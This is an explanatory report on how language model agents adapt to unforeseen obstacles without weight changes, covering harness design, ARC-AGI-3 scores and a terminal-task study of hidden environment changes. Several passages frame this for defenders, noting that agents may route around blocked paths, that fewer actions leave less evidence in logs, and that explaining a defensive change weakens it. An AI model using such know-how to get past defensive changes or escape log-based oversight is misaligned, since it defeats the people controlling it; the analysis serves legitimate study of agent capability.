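# How far language model agents can adapt to new obstacles without changing their weights

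## What it means to adapt without changing the weights

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next. A person gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug or compiling a sales report. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. The agent repeats the cycle, sometimes through dozens of actions, until the work is done or a person interrupts.

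Agents meet obstacles that nobody prepared them for, such as a moved file, an expired password, or a service that rejects a request it accepted the day before. Often the agent still finds a way to its goal, even though the language model's weights haven't changed since training. How far agents can adapt in this way matters both to people who rely on them and to people who want to stop one. A defender who blocks a route needs to know whether an agent can get around the block on the spot, or only after a change to its weights that later copies will also receive.

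### Weights, context and harness

The weights are the numbers inside a language model, usually billions of them. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Under this definition, a model can behave differently when its context changes, even though its weights stay the same, just as the same rule for squaring turns 3 into 9 and 4 into 16.

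The context is the input to that function. It is everything the model reads when it produces its next output, including instructions, the history of the run, the results of commands and any notes. Adding an error message to the context makes some next commands more likely and others less likely. By 2020 researchers had shown that this effect is strong enough to be useful. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) recounts that large models could by then perform a wide range of new tasks given a few worked examples in the context. In-context adaptation is any change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its context while its weights stay fixed.

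The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so other software, called the harness, has to reassemble the context at every step. The harness also runs the model's actions and stores its notes. Anthropic writes in its product glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter test with four conditions. A harness needs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, and tools through which the model can perceive and alter something outside itself. It must also decide what enters and leaves the context, and have at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model obeys instructions.

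Managing the context is difficult because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a Claude Code conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. An agent can therefore lose information it found earlier in the same task. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the ideal harness as one that gives the model everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

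Real harnesses fall short of this by very different amounts. In October 2026 the CLE Team ran the same six models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 600 professional assignments. With feedback and one resubmission allowed, the models completed an average of 28.17% of the assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.75% in OpenClaw. All six models did better in Hermes-Agent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Since the models were the same, the gap has to come from the surrounding software. The comparison does not show which part of that software is responsible, because a harness also runs tools and handles errors, and either could account for some of the difference. Still, a model's score is incomplete unless the harness is reported with it.

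### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* offers one formula for every way in which an agent can learn from experience:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights and s is the saved state, which consists of the notes, skills and code that the harness keeps outside the weights and feeds back into later contexts. The experience available at that point is e, which includes records of commands and their results, along with any rewards or feedback. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and saved state into new ones. The index n counts learning updates, each of which may draw on many actions. Further training on the records of past runs changes θ, while writing a line in a notes file changes s.

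For a model with frozen weights the rule shrinks to this:

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The weights don't change, so anything the agent keeps from one run to the next has to be stored in s. A lesson affects later runs only if it was written down and the harness loads it. For example, Claude Code keeps an index of the notes that the model writes for itself, and Anthropic specifies that only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it load when a session starts. A lesson on line 300 helps only if something leads the model to open the file.

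*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of saved state: text, such as prompts and memories; executable tools; and the code that governs how the agent's parts run together. Text has an effect only when the model reads it and acts on it, whereas a script that tries a second server when the first refuses will work even if the model has no record of why the script exists. Some agents also rewrite the code that governs how their parts run together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful ones for later generations.

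Lin and colleagues add that edits to text can be undone, while changes to the weights cannot be precisely rolled back. The point about weights applies only when an agent overwrites its only copy, since a developer who has kept the old weight file can load it again.

### Plasticity, and where the analogy bends

The biological distinction between plasticity and evolution fits much of this kind of adaptation. *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity* (Merilä and Hendry, 2014) uses "plasticity" to mean that individuals adjust their traits to the conditions they experience while their genes stay the same. Evolution changes the genetic make-up of a population, and offspring inherit the change. An agent that works around an obstacle with fixed weights looks like a case of plasticity.

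The likeness does not extend to inheritance. *Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* describes plasticity as the nonheritable part of the variation between organisms and includes learning in it. A chick does not hatch knowing the feeding sites its parent discovered, but a copied agent may well start with its parent's discoveries, because they are stored in files that anyone can copy. For agents, then, a heritable change is any change that a copy receives, whether in weights, harness or saved state.

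*Code Is the Body* (2026) presents OurArk, a system built around this idea. A new agent starts with a one-time copy of its parent's software. It can later ask the parent for recent changes, test them, and adopt or reject them. It can also import skills from unrelated agents that it trusts. An animal, by contrast, cannot inherit mutations that its parent acquires after the animal is born. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) likewise counts each member of an agent population as a working combination of model, memory, tools and computing resources. By this definition, copying the weights does not add a member until another agent is running and able to help add more.

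Weights are also a poor match for genes, because a model can pass on what it learned in training. Lamarck proposed this kind of inheritance for living things, and biology rejected it. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), each child model inherited a small file of extra weights from its parent, which was added to a frozen base model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The child then trained further on a new skill, using 300 new examples and 150 old ones to preserve earlier skills. Over six generations, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88, except in the arm that forced lineages to recombine.

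Lo and Zhao calculated how much faster a population adapts when individuals pass on what they learn. In their mathematical model, the environment shifts and the population has to move to a new best behaviour. With selection alone, a lineage that already behaves suitably has to outgrow the rest, which can take arbitrarily long if that lineage starts out rare. With inherited learning, the speed depends on how much of the remaining gap between current and best behaviour each generation closes. Cutting the growth lost to unsuitable behaviour to 1% of its initial value took 223 generations on average when each generation closed a hundredth of the remaining gap, 22 when it closed a tenth, and two when it closed nine tenths. The figure of 22 follows because lost growth rises roughly with the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its size, and 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times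 is about 0.1. The model assumes that offspring inherit the learned behaviour in full, but with real agents that depends on what the copying procedure includes.

### One moved file, three layers

Suppose an agent compiles a sales report every Monday from a file in the "data" folder, and one weekend a colleague moves the file to the "archive" folder.

On Monday the agent's first command fails because the file is missing. The agent lists the neighbouring folders, finds the file and completes the report. The new location now exists only in the context. If the harness discards the context when the run ends, next Monday's run repeats the failed command and the search. Claude Code comes close to this by default, because each new session starts without the earlier conversation. But it saves the old conversation to disk, and a user can resume it or "fork" it, which copies the whole history into a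 new session.

Now suppose the agent also writes the new location in its notes. The following Monday, the harness loads the note and the first command succeeds. A copy of the agent that receives the notes benefits too, but a copy made from the weights alone has to search again. Which copies receive a note can depend on the folder it is stored in. Claude Code stores the model's own notes in the user's home directory, and Anthropic warns that cloud sessions start from a fresh copy of the project and do not read that directory. Those sessions would read the same note if it were in an instructions file inside the shared project. Notes can also become outdated. If the colleague moves the file back, the agent will look in the wrong place first, which it would not have done without the note.

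To put the lesson into the weights, a developer would have to train the model on records of Mondays like this one. The training might produce a preference for the "archive" folder, which would be little use outside one office. It might instead produce a general habit of searching for a missing file before giving up, and then every copy of the new weights would have that habit without notes. It is wasteful to train local facts into a model when they can easily be stored as notes, but the case for training in general habits is much stronger.

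A moved file is a clear example of an obstacle, but an easy test. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call it a "weak novelty" when one obvious check reveals the new location. They prefer changes such as a tool that silently starts to behave differently, or a permission barrier that appears halfway through a task. These are better examples of a novel obstacle, which is a condition that defeats a strategy that would otherwise have worked for the agent, while the goal stays reachable.

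### Why adaptation has to be measured as a difference

If the agent delivers its report on the Monday after the move, it may not have adapted at all. Perhaps training gave it the habit of always listing the folders before opening anything, so the move never affected its work. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Bench* that a strong system can earn a high score "with no learning at all", while a weaker one improves with experience and still scores lower.

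The main result of *Continual Learning Exam* has this ambiguity. In October 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, completed 47.67% of the assignments with feedback and a second submission, compared with 42.17% with a single submission and no feedback. Both runs kept saved state from task to task, so, as the researchers acknowledge, neither figure shows how much the saved state helped. Measuring that would require another run that resets the harness before each task and keeps the model, tasks, feedback and budgets the same.

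Biologists also have to work out whether a change in a population's traits is genetic or plastic, meaning a response to the environment without genetic change. Red-billed gulls became smaller as the climate warmed, and Merilä and Hendry cite evidence that the change was plastic and probably a result of environmental stress, with no adaptive benefit. Biologists can use a common-garden study, which raises organisms from different populations under the same conditions so that differences in their surroundings cannot explain differences in their traits. Comparing past with present populations is harder because the earlier individuals are usually dead, and researchers have had to revive old seeds and resting eggs. This comparison is easy with agents because an experimenter who holds the weights can erase the notes, restore the old environment and run the same agent again.

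Most of the evidence on agents comes from two comparisons of this kind. Asawa and colleagues run an agent through a series of related tasks, letting it keep its experience from earlier ones, then run it on each task with no memory of the others. The second run is the stateless baseline, and the difference between the two scores is the gain. Singh and colleagues compare success on a task before and after a hidden change to the environment, keeping the instructions and the standard of success the same. The drop in success is the adaptation gap.

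Gain depends on what carries over from one task to the next, either in notes or in a context that the harness never clears, while the adaptation gap depends on what the agent can work out within a single run. An agent that finds the moved file every Monday but never writes down its location would have a small adaptation gap and no gain.

Subtraction also creates problems. Gain can be negative when stale notes do more harm than good. And if an agent nearly always failed before the hidden change, its success rate can't fall much further, so its gap will be small however badly it adapts. Singh and colleagues therefore interpret the gap alongside the two success rates used to calculate it.

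## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games

Testing a model on tasks unlike anything in its training makes it less likely that a trained habit is mistaken for adaptation. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to do this with 135 small video games that come without instructions. ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, launched it on 25 March 2026. The commercial models on its leaderboard play with fixed weights, so anything they work out about a game during play is in-context adaptation. Within eight months, the best score rose from 0.5% to 100%.

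### The games

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), gives the full prompt for models, which contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

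An in-house studio made the games by hand. Its designers could use only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can enclose one another, and things fall and bounce. They avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. To check that two games were different enough, the developers asked whether a single program that solved both could be no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

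Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less than usual.

Nearly 500 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each. About ten people played each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans on this basis, which doesn't mean that every player finished. In the play counts from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

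### Scoring by number of actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. For each level that the model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and a is the number the model used. A level that the model does not complete scores zero. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the game's score is the weighted average. The benchmark score is the mean over all games. A model that beats the human baseline earns a small bonus on that level, but no game can score more than the weighted share of levels completed. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline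 on a level.

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level of a five-level game. A model completes level 1 in 20 actions, level 2 in 40 and level 3 in 80, then runs out of actions on level 4. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 0.1125

The model completed three levels out of five and scored 11%. At human speed it would have scored 40% for the same three levels.

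The forum user momom2 objected that squaring the ratio and giving later levels more weight makes the score almost a yes-or-no test of whether a model plays as well as a good human player. The objection is reasonable for low scores, because very different performances can produce the same score. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.5% by clearing the first level at human speed in four of the 55 semi-private games, or by clearing the first level of all 55 with 3.7 times as many actions as a person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48%, not 100%, on the public games.

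### From under 1% to 100%

None of the four frontier models that ARC Prize tested at launch scored above 0.50%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported similar results for two newer models. Scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

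Later models have done slightly better. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-harness scores that the foundation released on 4 December, the highest being 81.2%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
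| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2's figure most likely comes from a Provider Adapter run. ARC Prize's table does not label the harness, but its entries for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match those models' Provider Adapter scores.

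### How the earlier models failed

For its May analysis, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, including both the models' moves and their reasoning. Staff wrote out the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs because the standard test did not return it.

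Most often, a model made a correct observation but never turned it into a general rule. In the game cd82, the player reproduces a target pattern by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had recorded that another key poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished it.

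Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, so the knowledge stored in their weights hindered them. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as though it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. It also scored zero. In other runs, models mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong and spent their moves testing controls that didn't exist in the games they were playing.

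In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus decided that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Winning the first level had made its false theory look confirmed, and an agent that writes a note after every success would have saved that theory for later runs.

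ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 listed many possibilities, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any.

### What Astra did differently

GPT-6 Astra wrote itself unusually compact notes. In the game s5i5, the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. One of Astra's notes for it was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, with 8 and 10 standing for their colours. Another note matched each control to the coordinates of the cell that operates it. In another game, wa30, Astra kept track of the turn number, its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

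Notes like these connect each control to its effect and put the steps in order, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. Opus 5 worked this way before Astra. In July, The Decoder reported that it had translated games into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program that found routes, then added others for combat and for the patrols' movements. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the board.

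In the Provider Adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the benchmark's makers, who had expected before launch that even a model that solved a game would need to explore more than a person. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This may be one reason scores rose so abruptly.

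Astra used few actions but a lot of computation. The same run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The low action count should worry defenders more than the heavy computation, because actions can show up in a system's logs, and an agent that needs fewer of them leaves less evidence to notice.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

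The standard harness, which is the same for every developer, carries the model's visible reply over to the next move, so the model can keep notes but loses its private reasoning. OpenAI examined the effects in July with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model could see its past actions and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch at each move. The harness also began dropping the oldest entries once the history passed 175,000 characters.

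OpenAI then ran the model with its private reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarizes long histories, as Claude Code also does. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Provider Adapter gave Astra the same two features. Its best score rose about 37 points, from 62.7% in the standard harness to 99.9% with the adapter, but those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gain was 36 points at the maximum setting, 45 at "high" and 80 at "low", where the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% and cost less to run at every effort setting, including "none". The weights were the same throughout, so Astra's low scores in the standard harness were largely due to what that harness discarded.

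The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

Lost reasoning may also explain some of the failures that ARC Prize described in May. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as one would expect from a model that loses its reasoning after every move. Lost reasoning does not explain as easily why Opus 4.7 stuck to wrong theories.

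According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. It has since begun to publish scores both with and without those settings. The standard harness has a clear advantage for comparing developers. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to how far a model can adapt with fixed weights, because it is closer to how developers deploy their models and because human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

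### How much belongs to the weights

Scores in the table's standard column rose from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in November. The harness cannot explain this rise, because the interface stayed minimal while the models changed. Some of the improvement could come from software that developers run behind their own interfaces, which ARC Prize cannot inspect, but new weights are more likely to be the main cause. A comparison between two OpenAI models, both run with reasoning retained and compaction on, also suggests this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games in July, and Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder semi-private games in September.

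Some results seem to contradict this, because older models have scored nearly 100% with elaborate harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against the moves so far and uses it to plan. Schema reached about 99% in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% with Opus 5, which had scored 30% in the standard harness.

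However, both results come from the public games, which harness builders can study in advance. Schema also reran its weaker games with a second model and kept the better score. ARC Prize has shown how little a public score can mean by releasing a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's tests with Opus 4.6 are more informative. A Duke University harness developed on three other games raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The weights could evidently support good play when the harness supplied a suitable procedure, but the harness did not enable the model to find one for bp35.

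Astra needed less of this help. Schema's designers built a process that made models write down a game's rules formally, whereas Astra developed its own notation in the standard harness, with the same short prompt as every other model. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that techniques would move from the harness into the model in this way. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which users asked models to write out intermediate steps, and which OpenAI later built into o1, its first reasoning model.

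Experience in the ARC-AGI-3 competition supports this. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, which covered entries up to the end of June. Its entry used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing Python. The team told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had hurt performance and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the board.

Training also improves this ability unevenly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists them at 72.44% and 2.55%. The harness may differ between those two entries, and the adapter raised Astra's score a great deal, so the gap may not come only from the weights. Still, a model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from given examples without being good at finding the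 examples through play.

How far a model can adapt in context therefore depends on its training. Astra did not need new weights for each game, but it relied on weights that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not have. If an obstacle defeats every current agent, the next model may still overcome it on the first attempt, without having trained on it.

The games may have been less unfamiliar to Astra than intended. ARC Prize believes that developers trained earlier models, deliberately or not, on large amounts of material resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3, which used those benchmarks' number code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. If Astra was similarly trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, its result would reflect practised skill more than adaptation to novelty. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, which limits how much such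 training could have helped but does not rule out that it did.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. It notes that the games have deterministic rules, closed goals and a tightly bounded format, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

Each of these properties makes adaptation easier. Under deterministic rules, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful test can establish what a control does. An agent can conclude less from a failed server request, because the same request might succeed a minute later. A closed goal means that there is a definite winning state and the next level appears when the player reaches it, whereas an agent compiling a report may get no sign that it has used the wrong figures. With at most seven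 kinds of action, a player can try every key within a few moves.

The games also have no opponent who changes them to keep the player out, and their rules do not change without notice partway through a level. A player starts without a strategy that has always worked in that game. An agent that meets a new obstacle in a familiar task has such a strategy and must first notice that the strategy no longer works.

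## Terminal tasks with one hidden change

In September 2026, Singh and colleagues measured how well seven models cope when a familiar strategy stops working. The models worked as agents in a terminal, a text interface for giving commands to a computer, on jobs such as counting errors in log files or repairing a package installer. Each task had two versions, and the second changed one thing about the computer that the instructions did not mention.

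Terminal tasks with one hidden change are the closest laboratory test to a defensive change, meaning any alteration to systems, rules or access that removes a route an agent was using.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues built the changed versions with AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model. One task asks for an archive that contains exactly two log files, with no folder names in front of the file names. The obvious strategy, running the standard archiving command, assumes that the command stores file names as given.

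AGNI first has GPT-5.5 attempt the original task eight times, and drops the task if every attempt fails. A second call to GPT-5.5 compares the attempts with a reference solution (a script that passes the tests) and lists assumptions that the strategies relied on but the instructions did not guarantee. GPT-5.5 then proposes changes that would each make one of these assumptions false, and AGNI discards duplicates and proposals that seem impractical or unlikely to affect behaviour.

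For each remaining proposal, GPT-5.5 edits the computer's files or settings and writes an adapted solution. In the archive task, a new setting makes the command put "raw/" in front of every file name. The command still produces an archive, but the names inside it are wrong.

AGNI keeps a changed task only if it passes four checks:

1. The adapted solution succeeds, so the task is still possible.
2. The original reference solution fails, so the change matters.
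3. GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts, without being told about the change.
4. Every successful attempt shows the agent dealing with the change, and no attempt tries to cheat the tests.

A random change would often fail one of the first two checks, because it would leave the strategy intact or make the task impossible.

The changes fall into four kinds:

| Kind | What differs | Example |
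|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the agent finds when it looks | A file with a similar name sits beside the right one |
| Control | Which tools and commands the agent can use | The usual tool for reading the end of a file is missing, but another tool can do the job |
| Constraints | What the agent may do or has the resources to do | The output folder is read-only |
| Dynamics | How the computer responds to a command | A sorting command puts lines in a different order because the language setting has changed |

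The final sets contain 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals (ET-eval), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2).

### Gap, disclosure gain and recovery fraction

The adaptation gap is the drop in success from the original tasks to the changed ones. To find out how much of it comes from not knowing about the change, the study also ran the changed tasks with a short note that describes the change but gives no advice on handling it. This third success rate yields two further quantities:

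disclosure gain = changed with note − changed

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

On ET-eval, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 97.0% of attempts at the original tasks and 74.5% at the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. Recovery fractions for the seven models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% and averaged 71.7%. If GPT-5.5 recovered the average fraction, its disclosure gain would be about 16 points (0.717 × 22.5), and the note would raise its success rate to about 91%. Its gain would be 13.3 points at the lowest fraction and 18.5 points at the highest.

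The note therefore restores most of the performance lost to the change. The remaining gap reflects the difficulty of acting well even when the model knows about the change. A model that reads the note can also plan around the change from the start, which is easier than abandoning a plan halfway, so the note does more than save the model the effort of finding out what happened. The result suggests that a defender's change loses much of its effect if an error message or a public announcement explains it.

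### Scores for seven models

All seven models ran in the same harness, Terminus-2, with five attempts per task and at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives each adaptation gap in percentage points, followed in brackets by the percentage success rates on the original and changed tasks. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two rates shown.

| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
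|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
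| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set, and scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict the size of the drop. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones.

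The average gap on TB-2 is small partly because several models had little success there to lose, so it does not show that they adapted much better. Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps on TB-2, at 14.3 and 12.4 points, but Mistral lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi about a sixth. As a share of original success, the average loss was 37% on ET-eval, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on TB-2.

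GPT-5.5 solved at least seven in ten of the changed terminal tasks in each set, which is surprisingly good for a model that scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in May. One likely reason is that an agent has more information in a terminal than in ARC-AGI-3. It can read error messages and configuration files, and it learned a great deal about such systems in training. When one part of the system changes, the rest of that knowledge is still valid.

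More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed ET-eval tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, and the gap between its scores on original and changed tasks shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3% on changed tasks, but its gap narrowed by only four points because it also got better at the original tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort (74.7%) and fell to 70.8% at high effort. Even with reasoning switched off, Kimi solved more changed tasks than GPT-5.4-mini did at its highest setting, so reasoning effort cannot explain most of the differences between models.

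### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To find where attempts went wrong, Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5-based judge label each step of the runs on changed ET-eval tasks. An agent recognizes a change when it treats some evidence of it as unexpected. It diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to respond, and it revises its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

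| Model | Recognized | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed changes equally often. After noticing one, GPT-5.5 nearly always reached a working revision, while Grok did so in about six cases out of ten. Grok also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. ARC Prize found a similar weakness in the earlier models that played its games. They often made a correct observation but didn't work out what followed from it.

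Singh and colleagues conclude that recognition alone does not explain the adaptation gap. That is true of the comparison between these two models, but most of GPT-5.5's own losses came at the recognition stage. It failed to recognize the change in 19.4% of runs and lost only another three percentage points between recognition and revision. For a strong model, the hardest changes may be those that produce no obvious error.

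In one of the study's examples, the task was to build a login service, and a hidden setting pointed the service to a database script that did not exist. The program built normally and failed only on launch. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched it, read the error and fixed the problem. In another, GPT-5.5 checked only that the program file existed, and the service failed all ten tests.

Diagnosis was also correlated with success among the weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B completed the task in 64% of the runs where it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, compared with 22% of the runs where it revised without one. Some of that difference is probably because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

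### Training for hidden changes

The experiments so far kept the weights fixed. Singh and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to see whether training would help them adapt. They mostly used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the more successful attempts. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display.

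The ordinary training set had 8,000 unmodified tasks. For the other sets, half of the tasks had hidden changes made by AGNI. These were either changed versions of the other half (paired) or changed versions of different tasks (unpaired). Results for Qwen3-8B on ET-eval, which shares no tasks with the training sets, were as follows:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
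| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| Half changed, unpaired, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Half changed, paired, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| Paired, with stated intentions, GRPO | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

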